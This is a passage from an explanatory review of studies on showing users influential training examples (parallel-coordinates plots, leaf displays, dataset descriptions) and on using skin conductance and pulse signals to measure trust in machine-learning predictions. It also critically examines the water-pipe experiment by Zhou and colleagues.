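In *Physiological Indicators for User Trust in Machine Learning with Influence Enhanced Fact-Checking*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues drew influential training examples as lines in a parallel-coordinates plot, the display used in the 2019 experiment on water-pipe failures. The plot had five vertical axes, one each for a pipe's diameter, length, age, number of past failures, and whether it failed in the year being checked. Each pipe was a line joining its values across the axes. The pipe whose failure the model was predicting appeared in red, and a thicker line meant a more influential training pipe.

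Here is an invented example with three pipes. The numbers in brackets give the height of the line on each axis, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A positive influence supports the model's prediction that the red pipe will fail.

| | Diameter (100–300 mm) | Length (0–200 m) | Age (0–100 years) | Past failures (0–4) | Failed this year | Influence | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe to predict | 150 (0.25) | 80 (0.40) | 60 (0.60) | 2 (0.50) | unknown | none | red |
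| Training pipe A | 200 (0.50) | 100 (0.50) | 70 (0.70) | 3 (0.75) | yes (1.00) | +0.8 | 4 pixels wide |
| Training pipe B | 300 (1.00) | 60 (0.30) | 20 (0.20) | 0 (0.00) | no (0.00) | −0.2 | 1 pixel wide |

Pipe A's thick line runs a little above the red one throughout and ends at "yes". Pipe B's thin line starts at the top of the diameter axis, crosses the other two before the length axis, and stays below them until it ends at "no". The user can see at a glance that the more influential pipe failed and that it resembles the one in question.

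The width does not show that B counted against the prediction, because a line for −0.2 looks the same as a line for +0.2. Zhou and colleagues' display already uses colour to distinguish the pipes, so showing the sign would require something else, such as dashed lines or a separate panel for examples that counted against the prediction.

As examples, they chose the ten training pipes with the highest influence and the ten with the lowest, and described them as the most and least similar to the pipe in question. But influence isn't the same as similarity, as the example of predicting a mean showed, and the lowest-ranked pipes can include the strongest opponents.

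Parallel-coordinates plots get harder to read as cases and features are added. *A Distance-preserving Matrix Sketch* (2020) blames clutter on both, and thins out a plot of air-traffic delays from 1,762 rows and 15 columns to 100 rows and 10 columns. Several things go wrong:

- Lines that share a value meet at one point. On a yes-or-no axis every line ends at one of two points, and on an axis in the middle of the plot the user needs colour to tell which line is which on the other side.
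- Users can easily compare two features only if their axes are next to each other. Five axes have 4 neighbouring pairs out of 10 possible ones, while twenty axes have 19 out of 190.
- Steep lines look more crowded than flat ones. Parallel lines that meet an axis 10 pixels apart have a gap of 10 pixels if they run horizontally, but only 5 if they climb at 60 degrees.

*Slope-Dependent Rendering of Parallel Coordinates to Reduce Density Distortion and Ghost Clusters* (2019) describes how the slopes of lines distort the apparent density of clusters and can make clusters appear where none exist. It proposes adjusting each line's width to its angle. An influence display can't easily do this because width already represents influence. *Angle-Uniform Parallel Coordinates* (2022) describes the drawbacks of two general ways to reduce clutter. Drawing only some of the cases loses the overall picture,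 and replacing lines with shaded density can blur local patterns.

There is little direct evidence on how well such plots work for users. In *AutoAIViz* (2019), ten people tried an interactive parallel-coordinates tool for comparing automatically built machine-learning models. Eight found it useful, though some complained that it was crowded. The participants' average rating of how well they understood the system rose from 2.4 to 3.6 out of 5. Their average trust rating rose from 2.7 to 3.3, but that increase could be due to chance. The study had no comparison group, so the increases may have come from spending time with the system rather than from the plot.

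Explaining something from a plot also seems to be harder than choosing the best option from it. In *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor* (2021), 41 data scientists and analysts at a company used plots designed to explain how trustworthy a prediction was. About 93% or more got each of three "select best" tasks right, but only 68% and 83% correctly identified the reason in two others.

### Leaves in grids, trees and graphs

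Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users’ Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, compared several ways of showing the same examples. Their 33 participants, all staff at a US research laboratory, played assistant botanists. In each trial they saw a leaf and a classifier's suggestion, such as "hazel", and decided whether to follow it. The classifier, a support vector machine that used 14 numerical features, was right 71% of the time. The data covered 125 leaves from ten kinds of plant.

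An algorithm called "Escape Routes" picked the training leaves to show:

1. Treat the new leaf and all the training leaves as points in the classifier's internal representation, and link each point to its nearest neighbours (typically eight).
2. Find the shortest path along these links from the new leaf to every training leaf. Together the paths form a tree with the new leaf at its root.
3. Follow each path outwards and cut it after the first leaf that does not belong to the predicted class.
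4. Delete any branch that never leaves the predicted class.

Suppose the classifier suggests hazel, and one path runs from the new leaf through hazel 1, hazel 2, primrose 1 and primrose 2. Step 3 removes primrose 2. If another path runs through hazel 3 and ends at hazel 4, step 4 removes both of those leaves. The user then sees hazel 1, hazel 2 and primrose 1, which show a gradual change from the new leaf to the nearest rival. The algorithm selects leaves by similarity and class, so they may not have had much influence on the prediction.

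Yang and colleagues arranged the chosen leaves in three layouts. The grid had one column per class, with the most similar leaves at the top. The tree had the new leaf at the top, with paths down to leaves of other classes. The graph had more links between neighbouring leaves, and the new leaf tended to be in the centre, with other classes towards the edge.

Each leaf appeared either as a greyscale photograph or as a rose chart, a circular chart with one petal for each of the 14 features. The rose charts showed what the classifier used, but Yang and colleagues left out the features' names to avoid overwhelming people.

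Every participant worked through all three layouts and a condition without examples, once with photographs and once with rose charts. In each of these eight conditions, the classifier made 20 right suggestions and 7 wrong ones over 27 main trials. After each decision, participants learned whether the classifier had been right. A participant who always followed it would have made good decisions in 74% of these trials.

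The three main measures were the shares of trials in which participants made a good decision, followed a wrong suggestion, or rejected a right one. Yang and colleagues call these appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust, but all three measure reliance because they record what people did. In the text, Yang and colleagues report the results as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, where 0.8 is conventionally considered large. The table shows the example figures they quote for each comparison, with 95% confidence intervals.

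| Comparison | Good decisions ("appropriate trust") | Followed a wrong suggestion ("overtrust") | Rejected a right suggestion ("undertrust") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples vs no examples | +0.84 (0.58 to 1.11) | −1.01 (−1.66 to −0.42) | −0.41 (−0.58 to −0.22) with photographs; inconclusive with rose charts |
| Photographs vs rose charts | +1.90 (1.60 to 2.20) | −1.63 (−1.88 to −1.40) | −1.13 (−1.33 to −0.90) |

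With photographs, the examples reduced both overreliance and underreliance, which a display that only raised trust would not do. Yang and colleagues describe performance with the best displays as nearly perfect.

The layout mattered much less. With photographs, all three layouts led to similar decisions (one difference was 0.09, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.45). Participants rated the graph as less helpful than the tree, and some had to search the graph for the new leaf. With rose charts, the tree and the graph led to better decisions than the grid, even though most participants preferred the grid. Yang and colleagues recommend a grid when each example is easy to understand and a tree when it isn't.

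Photographs may have done so much better because they contained details that the classifier's 14 numbers left out, and participants could check the suggestion by eye, comparing the new leaf with labelled leaves of the most likely species. If so, the display worked by helping people do the task themselves, which required no insight into the model. The rose charts were more faithful to the model but less useful for catching its mistakes. However, part of the gap may have nothing to do with the examples, because the new leaf was also shown as a photograph in one case and a rose chart in the other.

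Several features of the experiment limit what designers can learn from it. All the layouts used the same selection algorithm, so the experiment can't show whether influential leaves would have worked better or worse than those on the escape routes. Participants didn't give their own answer before seeing the suggestion, so RAIR and RSR can't be calculated. The condition without examples had the same feedback, but immediate feedback, which few workplaces could offer, may have taught people how to read the displays.

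### When every example has the predicted label

*Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested a display that leaves out the rival classes. In the experiment, 280 online participants screened X-ray images of baggage with help from an AI system for detecting objects such as guns and knives. For each detected object, one group saw two similar objects of the same class from the system's training data. A second group saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the detection, and a third group got no explanation. The system was right on the first 12 bags, wrong on the next 3, and right on the last 24.

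Among participants who got their assigned display with every bag, those who saw similar examples agreed with the system most often. The odds of agreeing were 0.59 times as high for participants who saw no explanation and 0.68 times as high for those who saw a saliency map. Agreeing was usually the correct choice, since the system was right on 36 of the 39 bags.

On the three bags where the system was wrong, though, people who saw saliency maps did better. Across all participants who saw explanations, the odds of agreeing with the system's errors were 0.30 times as high with saliency maps as with similar examples.

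The way the display picks its examples may be part of the reason. If the system mistakes a harmless object for a knife, the display shows two knives that look like it but none of the harmless objects a user would need for comparison. The leaf displays did include the rival species. This can't be the whole explanation, because half the participants faced missed objects instead of false alarms. For those bags, the display had no pictures, only a message that the system had found nothing resembling an illicit object. Wang and colleagues also chose the examples by visual similarity, so their result does not directly test influence.

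They also varied whether explanations appeared with every bag, only with difficult bags, or on request. This made no detectable difference to how often people agreed with the system. Participants who had to ask for explanations asked less often after the three errors than before, so an on-request display may go unused just when users have learned that the system makes mistakes.

### Describing the whole training set

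A designer can describe the training data as a whole instead of picking examples for each prediction. Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, wrote a set of questions and answers in five categories: how the data was collected, the demographics of the people in it, recommended uses, potential issues, and general information. They adapted these from "datasheets", a standard form of documentation for developers, and simplified them for ordinary users.

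In their main study, 27 people with varying knowledge of machine learning read such explanations for four imagined systems. Two explanations described fairly balanced data, and two contained warning signs such as small samples and lopsided demographics. On a scale from 6 to 42, median trust was appropriately lower for the systems with warning signs (26.5) than for those with balanced data (31, p < 0.001). Participants' expertise made no significant difference.

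However, the systems with warning signs were always those for bail decisions and recognising facial expressions, and the ones with balanced data were those for university admissions and speech recognition, so some of the difference in trust may reflect what people thought of those uses. Anik and Bunt also had no comparison group that saw no explanations. Five of the 27 participants said that they trusted the systems more simply because someone had provided an explanation, so a company could increase their trust by publishing almost any explanation.

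A description of the training data is the same for every prediction, so it mainly affects overall calibration. It can help with individual cases if users can see how well the data represents people like them. One participant said that an applicant from India would have reason to doubt an admissions system if only 1% of its training data came from Indian students. This warning is useful, but it applies to every Indian applicant, including those the model judges correctly.

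A good explanation of a flawed system should lower trust in it. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) reports that the better people understood visualisations explaining biased models, the less they trusted the models. A designer who chose among those visualisations by how much people trusted the model would therefore favour the ones people understood least.

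### Who wants to see training examples?

Most research on training data attribution has focused on calculating the scores, with little attention to who would use them. Nguyen and colleagues interviewed six developers and four users of machine-learning systems in areas such as health care and human resources. None had heard of the method. The developers spent much of their time on data and often traced errors back to it, so they could see a use for attribution. The users generally showed little interest in training data. The researchers concluded that developers were the main audience and surveyed 31 of them.

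The users' main difficulty, though, was knowing when to trust the system, which is the problem these displays are meant to solve. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the same interviews, gives the example of a doctor who would have liked to see similar cases for this purpose but had hardly any time to look at explanations. Someone in that position needs a display they can read at a glance, which favours a few photographs over a plot with twenty lines. Four users, recruited through the researchers' own contacts, are too few to show that users in general don't want training examples. In Anik and Bunt's study, all 27 participants wanted information about the data when the stakes were high.

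In the survey, developers looked at one wrong prediction by a bird-recognition app and one by a credit-scoring app, and set up the explanation they would find most useful. They could ask for one to ten training examples. They chose ten in 64% of cases, and nobody chose one or two. They wanted enough examples for an overview of the error but few enough to keep the analysis manageable. They disagreed on what the scores should measure: 39% of choices were for the effect of giving an example more weight, 38% for the effect of removing it, and 23% for the effect of changing its label.

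*The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2022) includes a questionnaire on what people would like to see visualised to increase their trust in the models they use. Four of the open-ended answers named the impact of the data on the output, and two named the raw data.

These preferences don't transfer easily to users deciding whether to follow a prediction. The developers in the survey already knew the prediction was wrong and were looking for the cause, while a user doesn't know whether a prediction is wrong and may have only seconds to decide.

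### Privacy of the displayed records

Many training sets consist of medical, financial or employment records, so showing users influential examples can expose private information. A display that shows a doctor the patient records that most influenced a prediction discloses them to someone who may never have treated those patients. Removing names often isn't enough, because a combination of age, home district and diagnosis can identify a person.

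Choosing examples by influence makes this worse because it tends to favour outliers, and unusual people are the easiest to recognise. Users can also collect records over time. If each prediction shows ten records, a user who keeps entering invented cases could in principle see the records of all 7,000 people in a training set after as few as 700 queries.

The simplest remedy is to show the records only to people who already have permission to see them. That may suit a hospital's own developers, but it rules out most users. A designer could also draw examples only from people who have consented, but this might leave out the most influential examples. Synthetic examples would protect real people better, but the model wasn't trained on them, so they didn't influence it.

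Another option is to make the records less precise, for instance by giving an age as "40 to 49", or to merge them into a group. In a parallel-coordinates plot, a shaded band could show the range of the ten most influential cases without drawing each case. This would fit the developers' preference for groups, but a broad band may hide the difference that would make a user doubt the prediction.

A common privacy safeguard is to show a group only if it has some minimum number of members, but this can hide useful warnings. The training data for Koh and Liang's hospital model included only four children. A summary saying "the four most influential patients were all children, and three were readmitted" would warn a doctor without showing anyone's full record. But anyone who knew that a particular child was among the four could infer that the child had probably been readmitted. Requiring at least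 five people per group would prevent this, but it would also suppress the warning.

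## What do skin conductance and pulse signals measure?

Researchers need a way to detect whether showing training examples changes how much a user trusts a prediction. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, describe trust as partly emotional and liable to shift during an interaction, so occasional ratings can miss much of the change. Sensors on the hand record skin conductance and pulse continuously without interrupting the task.

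Skin conductance and blood volume pulse (BVP) respond to arousal, the intensity of bodily activation, whether it comes from a pleasant experience, an unpleasant one or mental effort. They can indicate trust only indirectly, under the hypothesis that a user who trusts a prediction less becomes more vigilant or stressed, which raises arousal.

### From an event to a change in skin conductance

When a model's prediction surprises a user, brain regions involved in emotion and attention react, and signals travel along the sympathetic nerves, the branch of the involuntary nervous system that prepares the body for action. Some of these nerves end at sweat glands, which respond by pushing sweat up into their ducts. Because sweat is mostly salty water, the skin then conducts electricity better. Posada-Quintero and Chon (2020), in *Innovations in Electrodermal Activity Data Collection and Signal Processing*,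 compare the ducts to variable resistors wired in parallel. Current passes more easily as more ducts fill and as the sweat rises higher in them.

To measure skin conductance, a device applies a small constant voltage between two electrodes on the skin and records the current. Conductance is the current divided by the voltage, usually given in microsiemens (µS), or millionths of an ampere per volt. If 0.5 volts produces a current of 2.5 microamperes, the conductance is 5 µS. *Hybrid Feature Learning for Wearable Stress Detection* (2026) reports that the sensors pick up sweat gland activity even in the cold, when the skin looks dry.

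Most sweat glands mainly cool the body, but those on the palms and soles respond more to psychological events than to heat. Only the sympathetic branch of the nervous system controls them, which gives them a practical advantage over the heart as a source of measurements. However, the brain uses the same nerves for several purposes. Posada-Quintero and Chon list temperature control, gross movement, fine motor control, emotion and attention, all of which affect the signal. A rise in conductance therefore shows that the sympathetic nerves were active, but the cause could be a doubtful prediction, a warm room or the person shifting in their chair.

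### The slow level and the brief responses

A skin-conductance recording consists of a level, which drifts over minutes, and responses, which are brief rises on top of that level. The table gives typical values from Posada-Quintero and Chon and from *A Guide for Analysing Electrodermal Activity (EDA) & Skin Conductance Responses (SCRs)* by Braithwaite, Watson and colleagues (2015).

| Quantity | Typical value |
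|---|---|
| Level | 2–16 µS |
| Size of a response | 0.3–1.3 µS, seldom above 2–3 µS |
| Delay between an event and the start of a response | 1–5 seconds |
| Time from start to peak | 0.5–5 seconds |
| Responses with no identifiable trigger | 1–3 a minute at rest, 20–25 when highly aroused |

The signal usually falls more slowly than it rises, taking about 2 to 10 seconds to lose half of the increase.

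These delays make it hard to match responses to events. If a prediction appears, a chart follows two seconds later, and conductance starts to rise two seconds after that, the prediction or the chart could be the cause. Researchers therefore space events out and count only responses that begin within a set window after an event. *Transdiagnostic physiological correlates of unpredictable threat anticipation* (2026), a study of how people anticipate unpleasant stimuli, used a window of 0.9 to 3.5 seconds. When a user spends half a minute reading a display, there is no single event to measure from, so studies of such tasks tend to count every response, including those with no identifiable trigger.

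Skin conductance level is hard to interpret because 6 µS may be high for one person and low for another. Braithwaite and colleagues also warn against simply averaging the whole recording, because the average includes the skin conductance responses and so overestimates the level.

### What a pulse sensor on the finger records

A blood volume pulse (BVP) sensor shines light, usually infrared, into the finger and measures how much reaches a detector. The amount changes with the volume of blood under the sensor, so each heartbeat produces a wave in the signal. Researchers use both the height of the waves and the time between them.

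Sympathetic activity narrows the blood vessels in the finger, which makes the pulse waves smaller. Arousal should therefore raise skin conductance but reduce pulse height. Cold also narrows the vessels, though, and pulse height depends on how tightly the sensor presses and how thick the tissue is. Quigley, Gianaros and colleagues (2024), in *Publication guidelines for human heart rate and heart rate variability studies*, warn that this causes problems when researchers compare people or repeated sessions.

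The heart period is the time between two beats. Dividing 60,000 by the period in milliseconds gives the heart rate in beats per minute, so a period of 845 milliseconds is a rate of 71. Timing heartbeats at the finger is less exact than at the chest, where electrodes record a sharp electrical spike at each beat. The pulse wave in the finger has a rounded peak, and its arrival time depends on the state of the arteries between the heart and the finger.

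Heart rate is also a less direct measure of arousal than skin conductance, because two sets of nerves control it. Sympathetic nerves speed the heart up, and parasympathetic nerves, which dominate at rest, slow it down. Quigley and colleagues give the example of a typical 40-year-old whose heart would beat every 600 milliseconds without input from either. Parasympathetic activity adds 280 milliseconds and sympathetic activity subtracts 35, so the heart beats every 845 milliseconds. If that interval then drops to 795, you can't tell from heart rate alone whether sympathetic activity subtracted another 50 milliseconds or parasympathetic activity added 50 fewer.

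### The disputed ratio of low to high frequencies

The time between heartbeats varies constantly, and researchers have tried to use this heart rate variability to separate the effects of the two sets of nerves. They calculate how much of the variation in successive heart periods occurs at each frequency. *The LF/HF ratio does not accurately measure cardiac sympatho-vagal balance* (Billman, 2013) gives the usual bands as 0.15 to 0.4 cycles per second for high frequency (HF), which covers most normal breathing, and 0.04 to 0.15 for low frequency (LF).

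Supporters of the LF/HF ratio took HF variation as a sign of parasympathetic activity and LF variation as mainly a sign of sympathetic activity. On this view, the ratio would show the balance between the two, and a high ratio would suggest stress. Zhou and colleagues included the ratio among the pulse features in their 2019 experiment.

The assumption about HF is reasonable. The heart reacts to parasympathetic signals within about a beat, whereas its reaction to sympathetic signals starts after about 1.7 seconds and is too sluggish to follow each breath. But the evidence reviewed by Quigley and colleagues counts heavily against the assumption about LF:

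- Atropine, a drug that blocks parasympathetic effects, can abolish LF variation entirely at high doses.
- Tetraplegic patients whose injuries have cut the sympathetic pathways from the brain still show LF variation.
- Exercise increases sympathetic activity but has been found to reduce LF variation.

The best evidence that low-frequency variation in heart rate reflects sympathetic activity comes from tilting people upright, which increases that activity and shifts the variation towards low frequencies. Even in these tests, the correlation between the shift and the angle of tilt is rarely above 0.7.

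The idea of a balance is doubtful, because sympathetic and parasympathetic nerves can both become more active, or both less active, at the same time. *Interpreting heart rate variability in clinical context* (2026) points out that doubling parasympathetic activity could produce the same LF/HF ratio as halving sympathetic activity. *Everything Hertz* (2014) adds that there may be no mathematical basis for comparing LF with HF. Quigley and colleagues call using the ratio as an index of balance "no longer tenable".

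Breathing can also change the ratio without any change in stress. If someone slows from 12 breaths a minute (0.2 cycles per second) to 8 (0.13), the variation caused by breathing moves from the HF band to the LF band. Users might easily slow their breathing like this while concentrating on a chart. The ratio is also hard to measure during short tasks, because the slowest LF cycle takes 25 seconds and a 30-second decision contains barely one.

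### From the raw recording to a usable signal

Researchers usually attach skin-conductance electrodes to the palm or to the palm side of two fingers. They use the non-dominant hand so that the other is free to answer and the sensors stay fairly still. In the threat-anticipation study, researchers attached the electrodes five minutes before recording. Braithwaite and colleagues recommend a two-to-four-minute baseline with no set task, plus at least a minute of rest at the start of the recording. A baseline shows whether someone responds unusually strongly or weakly, and helps researchers recognise slow drift in the conductance level during a long session.

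The next step is smoothing, which removes electrical noise. Zhou and colleagues used a Hann window, which replaces each reading with an average of the readings around it, giving the closest ones the most weight. A wider window removes more noise, but it also flattens small responses and can merge responses that are close together.

Movement causes larger errors. A finger pressing on an electrode can produce a jump in conductance that resembles a response, and a deep breath can produce a real response unrelated to the task. Posada-Quintero and Chon describe an automatic check that rejects readings that are outside the plausible range, change too fast, were taken when the sensor's temperature suggested that nobody was wearing it, or are next to readings rejected for one of those reasons. It agreed with experts' visual judgements 92% of the time. It is best to remove sharp spikes before smoothing,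 because smoothing spreads them over the surrounding readings.

Software that detects heartbeats in a pulse signal may miss a beat or count one twice. If it misses a beat between two intervals of 800 milliseconds, it records one interval of 1,600, and the heart rate appears to fall from 75 to 37.5 beats per minute. One such error has little effect on the average heart rate over several minutes but can greatly distort heart rate variability. These problems are common in wearable devices. In *Reliability Assessment of Wearable Technologies for Physiological Measurements* (2026), researchers had to discard 14.1% of the data from one wristband to keep the heart rate realistic, in addition to the data they lost to movement. They could not interpret the skin-conductance signal from another device.

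Researchers then adjust for differences between people. Zhou and colleagues rescaled each participant's signal with the formula

$$z=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $x$ is a reading, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that participant's readings across all tasks. If one person averages 4 µS with a standard deviation of 0.5, a reading of 5 becomes +2. For someone who averages 12 with a standard deviation of 2, it takes a reading of 16 to reach +2. Another method places each reading between the person's own minimum and maximum, but Braithwaite and colleagues note that researchers can't be sure they have found the true extremes.

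Rescaling also discards each person's average level by setting it to zero, so a user who distrusted the model throughout looks the same overall as one who trusted it throughout. The rescaled signal can show only how a person's arousal differed between tasks. If someone's conductance hardly changes, dividing by the tiny standard deviation makes noise look like full-sized responses. The threat-anticipation study left 13 weak responders out of its skin-conductance analysis.

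Finally, software looks for peaks and ignores rises below some threshold. The traditional threshold is 0.05 µS, roughly the smallest movement people could see on a paper chart, but many researchers now use 0.01 to 0.03 µS and so count more responses. Counting gets harder when one response starts before the previous one has ended, which is most likely when arousal is high. Several algorithms are designed to separate overlapping responses from each other and from the level. Posada-Quintero and Chon ran five of them on the same recording and got very different results, so peak counts from two studies may not be comparable.

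### A worked example

Here is an invented 20-second recording, left in microsiemens to make the numbers easier to follow. The conductance changes smoothly between the values shown.

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance (µS) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

The recording contains two responses. The first rises from 5.0 to 5.4 between seconds 4 and 6, so its magnitude is 0.4 µS and its duration is 2 seconds. The second rises from 5.1 to 5.7 between seconds 12 and 15, with a magnitude of 0.6 µS and a duration of 3 seconds. (Duration here means the time from the start of the rise to the peak. A researcher who included the fall would get larger numbers.)

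Zhou and colleagues estimate the area of each response as a triangle, half of its duration times its magnitude:

$$\tfrac12\times2\times0.4+\tfrac12\times3\times0.6=0.4+0.9=1.3\ \text{µS·s}.$$

The areas have to be calculated separately and then added. Multiplying the summed duration by the summed magnitude and halving the result would give 2.5, almost twice the correct figure.

Now suppose the task takes 40 seconds and the second half of the recording is identical to the first. The user is no more aroused than before.

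| Feature | 20-second task | 40-second task |
|---|---|---|
| Number of peaks | 2 | 4 |
| Summed magnitude | 1.0 µS | 2.0 µS |
| Summed duration | 5 s | 10 s |
| Summed area | 1.3 µS·s | 2.6 µS·s |
| Peaks per second | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Magnitude per second | 0.05 µS | 0.05 µS |
| Largest magnitude | 0.6 µS | 0.6 µS |
| Average steepness of the rises | 0.2 µS/s | 0.2 µS/s |

The first four features double if the task lasts twice as long, even when arousal stays the same. In a study of displays, a user with twenty training examples to read will probably take longer than one with none, so a difference in summed duration between them could reflect reading time, arousal or both.

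Dividing by the length of the task, as Zhou and colleagues did to define several features, helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. If a user responds once, when the prediction appears, and then stays calm, the magnitude per second will be half as large in a 40-second task as in a 20-second one. Even the largest magnitude tends to grow with time, because a big response is more likely to occur during a longer task. The safest approach is to compare periods of equal length, as Braithwaite and colleagues recommend for counting peaks.

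### From arousal to trust

Psychologists have good evidence that skin conductance follows the intensity of arousal. The link between arousal and trust is much less certain. Distrust should make a user more vigilant if they still depend on the model and have something to lose, but a user who has decided that the model is useless may ignore it and relax. A user who trusts the model completely may still be highly aroused by an alarming prediction, such as a likely cancer. In their formal hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues predicted that the signals would correlate with trust, but not in which direction.

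Even if distrust reliably raised arousal, high arousal would not be a reliable sign of distrust, because difficult cases and displays that take effort to read can raise it too. Suppose a user distrusts 20 out of 100 predictions, and the signal is high for 16 of those and, for these other reasons, for 32 of the remaining 80. Software that treated every high reading as a sign of distrust would be right for only 16 of the 48 high readings, or one third.

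An experiment can reduce this problem by varying how trustworthy the model is while keeping the task's difficulty, its length and the amount of information on the screen the same. This is hard when the researchers want to test the display itself.

### Pupil size, gaze and brain recordings

Studies of trust also use signals from the eyes and brain. Pupils widen with arousal and mental effort, and a camera can measure this without touching the user. Pupils also respond strongly to light, so a switch from a dark screen to a bright chart can hide the effect of arousal or effort.

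Eye trackers record gaze, meaning where a person looks, for how long and in what order. Gaze shows what the user is attending to, which skin conductance can't. Someone who keeps checking the original data may doubt the prediction, but they may also just find the data interesting or hard to read.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltages from brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers either measure the strength of rhythms such as alpha waves (about 8 to 12 cycles per second) or average the brain's responses to many similar events. EEG can register a reaction within a fraction of a second, well before skin conductance starts to rise, but blinks and muscle movements easily contaminate the signal.

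Sekkati, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological sensing for situational awareness*, compare these signals as measures of situational awareness (how well people understand what is going on around them), not trust. They cite a systematic review of 25 studies in which eye movements had the most reliable link to direct tests of awareness. EEG was promising, but the evidence was limited. Skin conductance and heart rate variability responded to workload and stress, but results were mixed on whether they tracked awareness specifically.

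## What did the experiment combining influence displays and body signals find?

In 2019, Zhou and colleagues tried both proposals in one experiment. They showed people some of the training examples behind a model's predictions, asked how much they trusted each prediction, and recorded their skin conductance and pulse. People trusted predictions more when they saw the most influential examples than when they saw none, but only when the model's stated accuracy was 90%. At 55%, the examples made no detectable difference. A few features of the body signals also differed between displays, but not in the pattern you would expect if they tracked trust.

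### The task and the displays

Twenty-two people took part, most of them researchers or students, with an average age of 30. Each played a manager at a water company who had to decide whether to replace a pipe. To encourage effort, Zhou and colleagues told them that they were competing to produce the best budget plan in the time available.

The data came from 9,062 real water pipes in one region of a city. The models used each pipe's age, diameter, length and number of past failures. Zhou and colleagues report 108,745 "failure records", which is almost exactly twelve per pipe, so these are probably yearly records of whether each pipe failed rather than failures.

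The researchers trained two convolutional neural networks, a type best known for recognising images, on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. The larger network reached 90% accuracy after up to 1,300 training iterations, and the smaller one reached 55% after up to 700.

Each task had three steps:

1. Participants learned that a model predicted that a particular pipe would fail the next year, and that its accuracy was 90% or 55%.
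2. They saw the ten training pipes with the highest influence on the prediction, the ten with the lowest, both sets, or no training pipes. The pipes appeared as lines in a parallel-coordinates plot.
3. They decided whether to replace the pipe, then rated their trust in the prediction from 1 to 9.

The four displays and two accuracy levels made eight combinations. After two practice tasks, each participant worked through all eight twice, with different pipes the second time, giving 16 ratings per person and 352 in total. Zhou and colleagues don't mention any feedback about whether a pipe failed, so participants apparently could rely only on the stated accuracy and the display.

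Everyone saw every display, so it doesn't matter much if some people give higher ratings than others. The bottom-ten and top-ten displays contain the same number of pipes, so a difference in results between them can't simply come from having a chart to look at.

### Reported trust

Before comparing the displays, Zhou and colleagues rescaled each participant's ratings so that their lowest became 0 and their highest became 1. Someone whose ratings ran from 5 to 7 then counts as much as someone who used the whole scale. This removes differences in rating style but also hides the size of the effect, because a large rescaled difference could come from a single point on the original scale.

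With the 90% model, trust differed between the four displays (Friedman test, χ²(3) = 21.675, p < .001). Participants trusted the prediction more when they saw the top ten pipes than when they saw no pipes (p < .001) or the bottom ten (p < .001). They also trusted it more when they saw both sets than when they saw none (p < .004). Zhou and colleagues report no significant difference between the bottom ten and no pipes.

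No display made a significant difference to participants' trust in the 55% model. With each of the four displays, participants trusted the model with a stated accuracy of 90% more than the one with 55%, which agrees with the large experiments by Yin and colleagues.

For the follow-up tests, Zhou and colleagues divided the usual significance threshold of .05 by the number of displays, four, which gives .013. The standard correction divides by the number of pairs, and four displays make six pairs, so the threshold should have been .008. All three trust results are also significant at .008.

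A bigger problem is that the tests seem to count each participant twice. The follow-up Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences between two displays by size and adds up the ranks of those that go against the overall trend. A small sum is evidence of a real difference. For the top ten against no pipes, the reported figure is 102.0. The paper labels it Z, but a Z value that large is not plausible, so it must be the rank sum. With one pair of ratings per participant, the sum expected by chance is 126.5, so 102 would be unremarkable. A sum of 102 can give p < .001 only if the test used many more than 22 pairs, which means it treated each participant's two rounds as separate pairs.

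Two ratings of the same display by the same person aren't independent. If everyone's second rating had simply repeated the first, the effective sample would be half as large, and a p-value of .001 would become about .02. The pipes changed between rounds, so the effective sample probably shrank by less than half. The top ten probably did affect trust, but the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is.

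Zhou and colleagues also don't say whether they rotated the pipes among the displays. If the top-ten display always came with the same two pipes, those pipes could explain some of the difference in trust. For example, a prediction that an old pipe with four past failures will fail again is believable whatever the display shows.

### Which pipes were the bottom ten?

Zhou and colleagues describe the bottom ten as the pipes least similar to the one in question. But they don't mention ranking influence by absolute value, so the bottom ten may instead have been the pipes that did most to push the model towards predicting no failure.

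Their formula makes this harder to settle. It leaves out a constant factor from the effect of removing a pipe, on the grounds that the experiment needs only the ranking. But that constant is −1/N, where N is the number of training examples, and multiplying by a negative number reverses the ranking. Taken literally, the formula would put the opponents in the top ten and the supporters in the bottom ten. This may be just a slip in the write-up, since the code could have handled the sign correctly.

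The meaning of the trust result depends on whether the bottom ten pipes were irrelevant to the prediction or evidence against it. If they were irrelevant, participants trusted a prediction more when they saw relevant precedents, which is sensible. If they were evidence against it, participants trusted a prediction more after seeing only the supporting evidence than after seeing only the opposing evidence. That is also sensible, but because even wrong predictions have some supporting pipes, a designer could raise trust in almost any prediction by showing only those.

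Under the second reading, the display with both sets is the fairest of the three, and it also raised trust above the level with no pipes. People may have found the prediction more convincing even after seeing the strongest evidence against it, or they may not have recognised that evidence as counting against it, since line width alone doesn't show whether a pipe's influence is positive or negative.

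It is also unclear how accurate the influence scores were. The tests by Basu and colleagues showed that influence functions can give poor estimates in neural networks, and Zhou and colleagues do not report checking their scores against retraining.

### Why did trust rise only for the 90% model?

Zhou and colleagues compare their displays to online fact-checking. People often justify a decision by pointing to similar cases, and the most influential pipes give a manager such cases. A manager who sees that ten similar pipes have burst can explain to a colleague why this one should be replaced. This account of how engineers reason is plausible, and it explains why the top ten did better than the bottom ten.

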